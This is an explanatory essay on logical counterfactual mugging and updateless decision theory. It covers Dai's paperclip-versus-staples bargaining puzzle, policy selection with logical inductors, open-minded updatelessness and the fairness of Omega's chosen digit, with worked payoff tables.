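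If the millionth digit of pi is odd, Omega creates a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and puts the paperclip maximiser in control. If the digit is even, the universe can yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and the staples maximiser gets control. Either way, the universe can yield ten billion times as much of what the other agent wants as of what the agent in control wants.

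The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser confirms this by calculating it. The staples maximiser then asks for the universe, arguing that the paperclip maximiser, before it knew the digit, would have wanted a deal in which the winner handed over control. The paperclip maximiser is therefore in the same position as Nesov's agent when the digit was even.

### What the exchange is worth

Each agent can plan either to keep control if it wins or to hand it over. In the expected values, each parity has a probability of one half.

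| If they win | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Both hand it over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Only the paperclip maximiser hands it over | 10^20 staples | 10^10 staples | 0 | just over 5 × 10^19 |
| Only the staples maximiser hands it over | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 paperclips | just over 5 × 10^19 | 0 |

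Before the digit is known, a mutual promise is worth ten billion times as much to each agent as no promise. Once it is known, the paperclip maximiser loses all its 10^10 paperclips by keeping the promise and gains nothing. Nesov called this a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

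Let p be the probability that the paperclip maximiser assigns to an even digit. The exchange is better for it than keeping control when p × 10^20 > (1 − p) × 10^10, or when p is above about one in ten billion. In the mugging, the threshold was 1 in 101.

These figures assume that twice as many paperclips are twice as good. One commenter admitted to assuming this when the uncertainty was about quantum outcomes, but using the logarithm of the number of paperclips when it was about mathematics, and said the difference seemed unjustified. The exchange is attractive even on a logarithmic scale. If n paperclips are worth log10(1 + n), the expected value is about 5 for keeping control and about 10 for exchanging it.

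But the exchange does require goals that differ without being opposed. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined one agent that wants to maximize paperclips minus staples and another that wants to maximize staples minus paperclips. If these two played Dai's game, every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Each would have an expected payoff of zero with or without the exchange, so neither would have a reason to make a deal.

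### A reward that depends on another agent

The offer in the mugging is incomplete until someone specifies how Omega works out what the agent would have done. Dai thought the new puzzle avoided this difficulty. The puzzle can leave open how the staples maximiser would judge its counterpart in the impossible world where it had won, because that is for a solution to work out.

Another participant replied that the paperclip maximiser still has to consider that impossible world to know whether the offer is fair. This seems right, because the paperclip maximiser can't expect anything from the deal without predicting what the staples maximiser would have done after an even digit. The staples maximiser in that world would in turn be trying to predict what the paperclip maximiser does after an odd one. Dai's version makes the puzzle easier to state but doesn't solve the problem of reasoning about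 an impossible world.

The staples maximiser also has its own interests, so the paperclip maximiser can't assume that it would have kept its side of the deal. One commenter would hand over control only if they were sure that the staples maximiser would do the same in their place. Another saw no point in trading with an unknown program.

The first commenter added that two agents who decide in the same way wouldn't need discussion or even Omega. The paperclip maximiser should give up control as soon as it learned, perhaps from cosmological research, that the universe was better suited to staples. The commenter found this counterintuitive, perhaps because people can never be sure that they decide in the same way. The conclusion also requires some chance that a staples maximiser might have controlled a universe suited to paperclips, which Omega's announcement provides but cosmology alone doesn't.

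No one sets the terms either. Nesov mentioned that the agents could bargain over mixed strategies, in which a winner hands over control only with some probability. Suppose the staples maximiser always hands over control if it wins, and the paperclip maximiser does so with probability a. The staples maximiser then expects 0.5 × a × 10^20 staples, compared with 0.5 × 10^10 without a deal, so it gains whenever a is above one in ten billion. If a is one in a billion, it expects ten times as many staples as without a deal.

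The paperclip maximiser could therefore reply that, under the deal it would have made, it almost certainly keeps the universe. The agents' ignorance of the digit shows only that they would have made some deal. Equal terms are the natural choice for two agents in mirror-image positions, but the argument for them rests on fairness or symmetry.

### The case for keeping control

Nesov at first thought that the paperclip maximiser should keep the universe. The other agent is the staples maximiser that would have won if the digit had been even, and Nesov was willing to treat it as existing in some abstract sense. He applied his rule that agents in different outcomes may use whatever knowledge they share, which includes any digit of pi. If both agents use the digit, only the odd universe counts, and there the staples maximiser has nothing to offer in exchange.

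He later put the same case in terms of bargaining power. The winner decides whether the loser receives the 10^20 prize. An agent that doesn't know whether it has won may cooperate because it might be the loser. Once it knows it has won, it can't receive the prize, and the loser has no leverage over it. Learning the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so on this view it isn't paradoxical that the prize disappears.

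Ordinary deals work similarly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about agreements that might have to be made before a rapid advance in AI, gives the example of insuring a house against lightning. The owner and the insurer can both gain from a contract signed before a strike, but not from one signed after it.

The essay also calculates how the gains from sharing shrink as one side becomes more likely to win. Two great powers compete for 10,000 units of resources. The winner gets them all, the loser is left with 1 unit, and each power values resources logarithmically. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of competing, so an agreement to share leaves a surplus of 9,800 units. When one side is 99% likely to win, the surplus is only about 880 units. New evidence may move the odds either way, but Forethought proves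 that, on average, it can only reduce the surplus.

### The case for handing it over

A reply in the thread made an argument much like the successor argument. Before the paperclip maximiser can calculate the digit, Omega offers to replace the maximiser with an AI that will give up control. Accepting seems right because the exchange is the better gamble.

Nesov asked why the agent should change itself now if it will have time to calculate later. He thought binding oneself makes sense for an agent that will have too little computing power later, or that needs to reassure others who can't follow its reasoning. The reply was that the agent would have enough power later but still needed a reason to turn down the better gamble.

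This persuaded Nesov that his answer had a problem. An agent that doesn't know the digit can join a deal worth 5 × 10^19 paperclips. If it learns that the digit is odd, it can get at most 10^10, and if even, nothing. Learning the digit therefore lowers its expected value either way. "This doesn't sound right", he wrote, because there should be some way to reach the larger prize. He compared it to "agent simulates predictor", a puzzle in which an agent does worse because it takes too much information into account.

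Free information can't hurt an agent that acts alone, but here it also changes what the other agent can expect. If the other agent expects a winner to use the digit, it has no reason to promise anything. Similarly, if a homeowner and an insurer both learn today that lightning will strike tomorrow, the homeowner can't buy cover, but nobody concludes that the insurer should pay anyway. The fall in value is therefore weak evidence for handing over control.

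The case has to rest on the updateless principle that an agent should keep a deal it would have made. Someone who accepts that principle for a coin flip needs a reason to drop it for a digit of pi. Nesov's reason was that both sides share the digit, and in the four-agent analysis he tries to see what happens if they don't share it.

### Four agents, two of them impossible

Because the digit is odd, one pair of agents exists, a winning paperclip maximiser and a losing staples maximiser. Nesov suggested adding the pair that would have existed if the digit had been even.

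| Agent | Digit it finds | Position | If both winners keep control | If both winners hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Odd | Winner | 10^10 paperclips | 0 paperclips |
| Staples maximiser | Odd | Loser | 0 staples | 10^20 staples |
| Staples maximiser (impossible) | Even | Winner | 10^10 staples | 0 staples |
| Paperclip maximiser (impossible) | Even | Loser | 0 paperclips | 10^20 paperclips |

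All four try to coordinate by choosing a joint policy using only what they all know, which excludes the digit and who has won. Given only that knowledge, both goals do far better if winners hand over control. Each then follows the policy using its own information as well. The real paperclip maximiser finds that it is a winner, so it has to give up its universe.

Nesov thought that the impossible pair could still reason, even though they know that they are impossible. He compared them to Peano arithmetic with the added claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a theory that is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. He noted that the agents' case depends on what an agent can prove. The comparison is therefore weaker here, because a laptop can quickly refute the claim that the millionth digit is even.

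The analysis also assumes that it matters how many paperclips and staples there are in the impossible world, where the digit is even. Another commenter made that assumption explicit, saying that an agent can hand over control if it gives that world roughly equal weight and expects the staples maximiser to reciprocate there. The commenter then called the idea "silly and wrong". With Dai's amounts, the exchange looks good even if the agent gives the impossible world only a little over one ten-billionth of the weight it gives the real one.

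Nesov said that he no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about such problems, and the reply was "Good, I'm in a similar state." He later went back to the view that the winner should keep control, arguing that an informed winner holds all the bargaining power. He then added a note that he had changed his mind back again, which left the question open.

### Two people building one AI

Dai offered a more practical parallel. Two people are jointly building an AI and must agree on its goals. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will serve each person's goals, and Dai treats these as mathematical facts they haven't worked out. They could agree on a weighted average of their goals now, or they could program both sets of goals separately and let the AI set the weights with a formal bargaining rule once it knows more.

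Suppose the paperclip maximiser and the staples maximiser build the AI together, and each paperclip and each staple gets the same fixed weight. If the digit is odd, the AI makes 10^20 staples, and if it is even, 10^20 paperclips. This outcome is the same as the exchange of control, and each party expects 5 × 10^19 of what it wants.

If they wait, the AI might use the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If the AI can divide the universe's resources freely and both parties get nothing if they fail to agree, it gives half the resources to each goal. This produces 5 × 10^9 paperclips and 5 × 10^19 staples if the digit is odd, and the reverse if it is even. Before the digit is known, each party expects about 2.5 × 10^19 of what it wants, half as much as with fixed weights.

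People's goals are rarely as easy to measure as a count of paperclips and staples. Dai expected that weights chosen now would probably look wrong once the AI knew which combinations of the two people's goals it could achieve. Suppose they choose equal weights, and each unit of resources turns out to be worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second. An AI that maximises the weighted total spends everything on the first person's goals. The second person may have knowingly accepted that gamble, or may not have realised that a small difference in efficiency would decide how all the resources were spent.

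Fixed weights also work badly when the two people disagree about the odds. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to maximise a weighted sum of a group's goals, and finds that fixed weights are appropriate when members share the same beliefs but not when their beliefs differ. Suppose a universe is equally useful for both goals, and one person is 90% sure that the digit is odd while the other is 90% sure that it is even. Each would prefer an AI that serves only the first person if the digit is odd and only the second if it is even, since each then expects 90% of the universe instead of half. Fixed weights suit Dai's two maximisers well because they agree on the odds.

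In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) had already noticed that such mergers cause trouble for standard decision theory, because two rational AIs may refuse to merge into one that is rational in the standard sense yet agree to merge into one that isn't. In the bargaining puzzle, the timing of the merger also matters. Both maximisers would accept the AI with equal weights before anyone knows the digit, but the paperclip maximiser would reject it after learning that the digit is odd.

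A commenter extended the parallel to conflicting desires within one person. If mathematical uncertainty weren't a problem, the conflicting parts could merge into one agent with averaged goals. Because it is a problem, the commenter suggested keeping them separate until the person knows more. The reply was that this is the safe default anyway, because one shouldn't discard information without knowing that it is irrelevant. But as the paperclip example shows, parties who keep their options open this way lose the deals that depend on their not knowing who will benefit.

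Dai also mentioned a third possibility, that the two people should bargain as if they knew even less than they do. By the staples maximiser's reasoning, if they already know that the AI will serve one person's goals better, they should still choose weights as though they didn't. Dai didn't say which option was right, and his question about how much ignorance to feign applies here too.

As a compromise, Forethought suggests that parties make high-stakes deals early but agree to let a future AI model cancel any deal that was poorly conceived when they made it. A party that merely lost the bet would still have to pay. The essay gives a mathematical example in which one researcher's work depends on an unproven conjecture and another's depends on its being false. They agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other.

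Bad luck is easy to separate from bad reasoning when a deal depends on a coin toss, but when it depends on a conjecture or a digit of pi, the loser can say that a better reasoner would have known the answer from the start, so agreeing to it was a mistake. A cancellation clause for mathematical deals would therefore have to specify how much calculation the parties could reasonably have done before they agreed.

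## Choosing a policy after a fixed amount of computation

An agent could decide how to answer Omega using only what it can work out with a fixed amount of computation, and keep to that decision when it knows more. It might want to do this because an agent that acts on its latest beliefs can do badly.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a game between an agent that uses a logical inductor and a predictor with a far more powerful one. In each round, a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit when it acts, but the predictor learns it only much later. The agent takes either 5 points or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets 100 points multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Garrabrant divides all payoffs by 1,000, which doesn't affect the comparison.

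| Agent's policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if the bit is 0, otherwise 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if the bit is 1, otherwise 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs always takes the 10. If the bit is 1, the prediction is about what it would have done with a 0, so taking the 5 now only loses it 5 points. If the bit is 0, there is no reward to win. The predictor foresees this, so the agent averages 10 points instead of 57.5.

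This is counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, where a 0 is the case in which the agent is asked to pay and a 1 is the reward case. The agent loses because it uses its knowledge of the bit, not because the counterfactual is unclear. Garrabrant stipulates that the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. If the agent could bind itself before learning the bit, it would commit to taking the 5 on a 0, so it is not reflectively consistent.

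Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. For example, someone who doesn't know a secret may refuse to say so, even though this does them some social harm, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do know one.

An agent with ordinary probabilities could go back to its first estimate of the bit, one half, and choose the best policy from there. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its prices don't come from updating a fixed set of initial probabilities. A universal inductor has one but can already predict the digits of pi.

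### An early choice and a late action

*Predictable Exploration* suggests going back to an earlier stage of the inductor's calculations as a rough substitute. Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), turned this into a definite procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. An agent that has time to run its inductor to stage n does the following.

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n). The function f is part of the agent's design, and Demski's example is log n.
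2. It considers a set of policies. Each is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an action.
3. It estimates the payoff of each policy using only the prices at stage f(n), and chooses the best.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the new prices to the chosen policy, and does what the policy returns.

The agent can still use its later calculations. If a bookmaker offers a straight bet, the best policy at stage f(n) is to bet on whichever parity the stage-n prices favour. If Omega offers the mugging, the best policy is to pay regardless of the stage-n prices, assuming that Omega overwrites the agent's result or makes its forecast before anyone knows the digit. Paul Christiano commented that policy selection seemed very close to Dai's UDT2. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition, unlike UDT2, and is only mostly updateless, with f determining how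 updateless it is.

The agent also has to try some policies at random, because its prices for a policy it never follows can be badly wrong. Garrabrant shows this with an agent that can take either 5 or 10 and receives the amount it takes. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent would get nothing by taking the 10. The agent then takes the 5, which voids every bet about the 10, so the trader loses no money and the agent never learns that the bet was wrong.

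Random trials can mislead the agent too. Omega doesn't reward a trial payment it can't foresee, so the agent learns that paying is a waste of money. In Demski's version, the trials are unpredictable at stage f(n), but a predictor that can compute as far as stage n can foresee them. It responds to a trial as it would to a settled policy, so the agent learns what predictably paying is worth.

The early inductor may also have no prices for statements about problem n. For example, if f(n) is log n, just writing n in binary takes about f(n) digits. Demski's agent therefore estimates how well a policy would do in an unspecified problem whose early stage is f(n), and the policy looks up the details later.

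### Which digits the agent pays on

In the logical mugging, Demski's agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by stage f(n). The inductor then gives "the digit is odd" a probability of about 1/2, which favours paying. If the inductor has already computed that the digit is even, this probability is close to zero and the agent refuses.

The step counts in the next table are invented. Checking that 1+1 is even takes 5 steps, and finding the nth decimal digit of pi takes 100n steps. The agent has 10 trillion steps before it must answer, enough to settle every parity question in the table. The answer is always even, so Omega asks for the $100 each time.

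| Fact | Steps needed | Early budget of 10 billion | Early budget of 10 million | Early budget of 10,000 | Early budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1 is even | 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The 2nd decimal digit of pi (4) | 200 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| The 10,000th digit (8) | 1 million | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| An even digit near the millionth place | 100 million | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
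| An even digit near the billionth place | 100 billion | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

When the agent answers, it is equally sure of all five facts. The early budget alone determines which ones it pays on. Lowering the budget from 10 million steps to 10,000 changes its answer on Nesov's digit, and lowering it to 100 makes it pay on a digit that many schoolchildren know. With a budget below 5 steps, the agent would choose its policy before checking that 1+1 is even, and might pay there too.

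The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests, because with Nesov's lopsided amounts, paying is the better policy until the price of "odd" falls to about 1 cent. A quick but unreliable method that moved the price from 50 cents to 5 would not change the policy.

The early price can also be wrong. For example, a badly calibrated trader might push "odd" down to half a cent for a digit that nobody can yet calculate, and the agent would then refuse even though it knows nothing about the digit. Such mistakes become rarer as the inductor runs longer, which is a reason not to make the early stage too early.

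### The price of an earlier stage

A designer who wants the agent to pay on easier digits can choose an f that grows more slowly. Demski calls this a real trade-off, because the agent will then take longer to reach reasonable policies. He writes that to accept the mugging on easier facts, "you have to accept crazier possibilities." He calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no rule for choosing f.

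Demski's example of log n makes the early budget extremely small at any practical scale. If n is the 10 trillion steps in the table, the early budget is about 43 steps (using base 2), which isn't enough to find the second decimal digit of pi. To have an early budget of 10 million steps, the agent would need 2^10,000,000 steps in all, a number about three million digits long. Demski's results describe what the agent converges to as n grows without limit, so they don't show which f would suit an agent with a deadline.

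Crude early beliefs do damage when they favour a policy that ignores what the agent will learn, but are harmless if they lead the agent to rely on its later beliefs. Suppose a paperclip maximiser chooses its policy so early that it still assigns a probability of one in ten thousand to 1+1 being odd. A staples maximiser then proposes Dai's exchange, with the parity of 1+1 in place of the digit. The exchange is attractive at any probability above about one in ten billion, so the paperclip maximiser would choose a policy of handing over its universe for the sake of a world in which 1+1 is odd.

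In other cases in Demski's post, the agent needs to choose its policy earlier. In one, a predictor with less computing time than the agent puts money in a box if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent can calculate the prediction and is tempted to take both boxes. It does well only if it chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to foresee the choice and respond to it. The agent also needs to choose early if, before anyone can calculate the digit, Omega estimates whether the agent will pay. If f(n) is well below the amount of computation Omega can do by then, Omega can work out the agent's policy, and the agent can't yet know the digit.

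In another case, a designer builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, though better than never having existed. To get this right, the agent has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. Demski notes that policy selection would fail if the agent were told from the start that it exists, which may seem a reasonable thing to tell it. The right early stage therefore differs between problems, but the agent has to use a single f for all of them.

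Every choice of f seems to fail on one of Demski's problems. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent is crossing as a random trial. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing always earns nothing, and stop crossing. A smaller f only delays this. Christiano doubted the proof, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

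### Who should choose the early stage?

Demski asked whether an agent could avoid the chaos of a very early stage in a principled way, without learning things it ought to disregard. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested adding a second early stage. The agent would run its inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to use the prices at stage f(n), which would determine how it uses the prices at stage n.

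In the ladder of digits, let f(n) be 10 million steps and f(f(n)) be 10,000. At the first stage, after 10,000 steps, the agent can't calculate the 10,000th digit, so it expects $4,950 from a policy of paying. It therefore has no reason to let the middle stage, at 10 million steps, overrule that policy once it can calculate the digit. The agent now pays on every digit it can't calculate in 10,000 steps, as if that had been its only early budget. The middle stage is useful where the agent chose at the first stage to rely on it, but the boundary between paying and refusing depends on the first stage.

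Demski answered that it seemed better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. He wrote that an agent that disregards too much may give up control to "entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that learns too much may miss chances to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere. He considers both risks serious and does not expect a formula for f to settle the question.

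Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, agreed with him. Extra stages protect the agent from learning information it would rather have disregarded, but they leave more of the decision to a very early and rather foolish chooser. Soto thinks the general problem has no solution, because an agent can know which information to use only if it has thought for so long that it has already learned everything, or if it was lucky in its starting beliefs. He thinks researchers should study human starting beliefs and the situations that agents actually meet. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) adds that, as far as anyone knows, a fully satisfactory way of being updateless probably doesn't exist.

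Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, suggested that the agent look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski replied that a logical inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging or decide how to respond to it. The agent therefore has to do some calculation first, and its designer has to specify how much.

### A budget that grows with the question

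*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes a different way of setting the budget. When a later self asks its earlier self what to do, the earlier self may think for a time proportional to the length of the question. If it gets about 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of pi, it gets about 15 for the quadrillionth. This is far too little time to calculate either digit, so the agent pays on both. It refuses to pay on the third digit, which it already knows.

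The rule compares how hard a fact is to settle with how long it takes to state. Suppose again that computing each decimal place takes 100 steps, and that the agent gets 1,000 steps for each character needed to write the digit's position.

| Position of the digit | Characters | Steps allowed | Steps needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Refuses |
| 100 | 3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | Pays |
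| 10,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1 million | Pays |
| 10,000, written as 10,000 strokes | 10,000 | 10 million | 1 million | Refuses |

The post accepts the result in the last row, which follows from the rule. If Omega names the billionth digit by saying "1+1+1" for several months, the agent can work out the digit in the meantime and keep its money. The post also considers a sequence that is 0 in even places and 1 in odd places. Anyone can tell the value in place 206,892,346 as soon as they hear the number, so the agent refuses to treat it as a coin. It should also refuse to treat 1+1=2 as a coin, because checking it takes hardly longer than saying it.

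This is closer to ordinary intuition than a single fixed budget, which may be too small for one problem and too large for another. But Omega can get a different answer about the same digit by describing it differently, even though the description doesn't affect what the agent knew at the start. The 1,000 steps per character in the table are also arbitrary. A larger allowance would move the boundary beyond the 100th digit, though very remote digits would still take far more steps to compute than it permits.

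An ordinary logical inductor can't follow this rule. At any stage it has prices for a limited list of statements, and each price may depend on all the others, so it can't calculate one new price on request. The post therefore sorts statements by length into an infinite sequence of levels. To bet on a statement, a trader may look only at prices on the same level or below, and must carry its money up from level to level. The price of a long statement then depends on a finite number of other prices, which the early inductor can calculate on request. The post leaves other technical obstacles unsolved.

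### Revising the starting point

Policy selection fixes the agent's policy permanently. Demski was unhappy with this because he wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still have no reason to replace its way of deciding.

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents whose starting beliefs leave out something important. They were worried about AI systems that commit themselves too soon. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each driver has a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

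In their example, Alice plays chicken with a driver who predicts her policy and then moves first. She loses 1 if she backs down and 10 if they crash. She decides always to keep driving, expecting the other driver to foresee this and swerve, but the other driver keeps going. Alice realises that she had never considered a crazy driver who keeps going whatever she does. If she ignores this possibility, she may crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best. Always driving on would have had an expected loss of 10 times that probability, and always backing down loses 1, so she backs down if the probability is above one tenth.

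A sane opponent who knows this can exploit Alice by driving on until she thinks of the crazy driver. Macé and colleagues accept this risk because they think it is worse to follow a policy that Alice now considers a mistake.

They leave uncertainty about mathematics to later work. But on their definition, calculating a digit of pi shouldn't make the agent reconsider its decision. The agent always knew that the digit might be even, so the result is ordinary evidence and not a new possibility, and the agent would have to keep paying. It would reconsider if it first heard about No-mega, the predictor who rewards those who refuse Omega.

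*In defense of open minded UDT*, Demski's 2024 essay, argues for a broader kind of revision. Suppose an agent's starting beliefs give a probability of one half to waking up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act on everything they learn. If that reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth in order to earn it, however long it has lived there. A reader objected that there might be as many imaginary worlds with the opposite reward. Demski granted that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that the rewards would all cancel out.

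As a remedy, he proposes that the agent eventually update on every fact, a rule he calls Eventual Learning. This rule also uses a function f. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had at the earlier time f(t), and f(t) must grow without limit.

The choice of f determines how long the agent keeps paying when Omega returns every week with the same digit. Suppose the agent calculates the digit in week 10. If f(t) = t/2, the agent starts to use the result in week 20, after paying $1,900. If f(t) = log₂ t, it starts in week 1,024, nearly 20 years later, after paying $102,300. Demski doesn't say how fast f should grow, so the choice that policy selection left open remains unresolved.

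Readers disagreed about the principle. One argued that an agent can't tell in advance which facts are safe to learn, so it must either risk learning something harmful or keep relying on its starting beliefs forever. Demski thought that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time and keep part of the benefit of both approaches. The reader replied that the agent still has to choose in any single decision.

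Another reader would have an agent keep its starting probabilities about physics but learn about logic. The agent would pay when a coin has landed tails, but would eventually keep its money when a digit of pi is even. The reader expected a formal version of this view to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hadn't proved it.

Demski's essay also considers treating the agent's possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will make five offers on the same coin and the agent starts with $500. Paying k times leaves the agent with $500 − $100k in the asking case and $500 + $10,000k in the reward case. An agent that maximises the product of the two amounts pays twice, because the product is 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000 for two payments and 200 × 30,500 = 6,100,000 for three.

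In November 2025, Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its starting beliefs into hypotheses and works out how well it would do under each one if it acted on what it learned. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of its gains over that fallback across the hypotheses.

The fallback can decide whether the agent pays. If the two hypotheses are "even" and "odd", a policy of paying gains $10,000 under "odd" and loses $100 under "even". Paying is worse than the fallback under "even", so the hypotheses do not agree on it and the agent refuses. If two Omegas use the same digit, one asking for money when it is even and the other when it is odd, paying both gains $9,900 under either hypothesis, so the agent pays. It also pays if each hypothesis leaves the digit uncertain, because paying then has an expected gain of $4,950 under each. The designer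 therefore no longer needs to choose an early stage, but must choose how to divide the agent's beliefs into hypotheses.

The discussion of *Geometric UDT* centers on what the starting weights mean. It uses the example of an AI that gives equal weight to making rainbows and making puppies, where rainbows are easier to make. The AI should make rainbows if the weights express what people want, but it should find out what people want if the weights express uncertainty about that. The same distinction applies to the digit. If an agent gives the odd case a weight of one half because that is how much it cares about that case, it has a reason to keep paying after it calculates the digit. If the one half was only a guess about the digit, it does not.

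LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, defines the approach as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. That definition covers all of these proposals but doesn't specify how much the probabilities can change.

A comment on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades*, a March 2026 essay about trade between parties who never meet, describes another disadvantage of settling one's policy early, though the essay itself doesn't discuss logical coins. The commenter thinks that choosing a policy updatelessly is the best way for an agent to use the coordination that already exists between its possible versions, but that it doesn't help the agent begin coordinating with strangers. To do that, the agent has to start letting some new calculation influence its policy, such as a contract that the strangers also follow. Dai's two maximisers would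 need something like this if neither had thought of the other when it fixed its policy.

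## When it matters who chose the digit

A computing budget measures how hard a digit is to find but doesn't explain why Omega chose it. The 10,000th digit of pi is always 8, but Omega could have asked about the 10,001st, which is 5, and the agent would then have been in the reward case.

### A random position

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov suggests treating the digit's position as a random variable. Omega draws a position, looks up the digit there and makes the usual offer. The counterfactual changes only the position.

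Suppose the draw gives position 10,001 and the agent's program pays only if the digit is odd. Omega runs the program on position 10,000 instead, and the program calculates an 8 and doesn't pay. Nothing in this run is false, because the digit at position 10,000 really is 8. Even a program that calculates the digit by two unrelated formulas gets 8 from both, so it can't tell that the run is hypothetical. The 2012 objection, that nobody can say what an agent would do after verifying a false parity, doesn't apply here.

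The digits don't have to be hard to calculate either. A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* imagined Omega using a quantum coin to pick a position from 1 to 84, and thought that the winner should then hand over control. Of the first 84 decimal digits of pi, 43 are even and 41 are odd. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth (41 × $10,000 − 43 × $100) / 84, or about $4,830. An agent that has memorized all 84 digits calculates the same value, since it doesn't know which one Omega will draw.

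Omega needs a rule for choosing the substitute position. If it always used the second decimal place, where the digit is 4, a program could pay only when asked about that place. It would collect every reward and earn $50 more on average than a program that always pays. Omega can prevent this by drawing the substitute at random from the 43 places where the digit is even. On average, a program that refuses at one of those places then saves about $1.19 but loses about $113.50 in rewards.

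### An Omega that already knew the answer

Nesov's offer uses a fixed digit. A commenter on his post pointed out that Omega could have known the digit beforehand and could reliably extract money by asking only about even digits. It would collect $100 from every payer and never give out a reward.

Whether such an Omega would be lying depends on what its counterfactual holds fixed. If the 10,000th digit had been odd, Omega would have picked another digit and still asked for $100, so its promise of $10,000 looks false. But if the position is held fixed, Omega might truthfully say that it would have paid on finding an odd digit there, since it makes sure that it never finds one.

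Nesov replied that Omega "is not trying to win" and that its decision to make the offer doesn't depend on the answer, just as in the coin version. The coin version needs the same stipulation, because an Omega that tossed coins in private and visited people only after tails would also collect from everyone willing to pay. The reply puts the digit and the coin on an equal footing, but an agent that meets Omega would still want evidence that the stipulation holds.

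It may not need much evidence. Let c be the share of offers that come from an Omega that asks only about even digits, and suppose the rest are fair. A policy of paying is worth

(1 − c) × $4,950 − c × $100,

which is positive as long as c is below about 98%. With the $2 and $1 of the 2018 version, c has to be below one third. What counts is the share of offers, not the share of Omegas. With Nesov's amounts, a single rigged Omega could make refusing the better policy by making 50 offers for every fair one.

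The question came up again in the comments on *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. A reader pointed out that Omega has to choose both the formula that serves as the logical coin and the answer that brings the reward, and that Omega's honesty doesn't make those choices fair. The reader would have trusted an Omega that rolled a die to pick from a set of statements, half of them true, or one that hadn't calculated the digit when it decided to make the bet and thought both parities equally likely. The reply was that the coin's fairness comes from the agent's own initial uncertainty, and that Omega's program plays the game unconditionally.

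That assumption doesn't rule out rigging. A program that always asks about the 10,000th digit has no such branch, but its programmer may have chosen the 10,000th digit because it is even. An Omega that checked positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for an even digit would find 1, 5, 9 and 9, then stop at the 10,000th, which is even. Nothing suggests that Nesov chose his example this way, but an agent couldn't tell from the offer alone whether the digit had been chosen for being even.

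The commenter who proposed the 84 positions also considered this kind of search, and thought that if Omega looks for a round position with the parity it wants, the right answer depends on Omega's motives, unless a quantum coin decided which parity to look for. A later commenter on logical coins had Omega state its terms, say that it hadn't yet looked up the digit, and only then look it up, so that Omega couldn't have selected the digit by its parity.

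### Ten fingers and a coin

The fullest argument about fairness is in the comments to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. One participant argued that a quantum coin makes the outcome independent of what Omega wants but a logical coin doesn't, so an agent facing a logical coin can't ignore Omega's inner workings.

Someone replied by asking about an agent that cares only about a single world, whose program has the millionth digit written into it. The participant asked who wrote the program. If a second Omega did, the same doubt applies to the second Omega. If the program is the laws of physics, uncertainty about the digit is like uncertainty about an ordinary coin, but then nobody would face a bargain that depended on 2+2=5. The person who had replied answered that an agent might have to accept bargains on harder facts, which its later self would find as trivial as 2+2=4.

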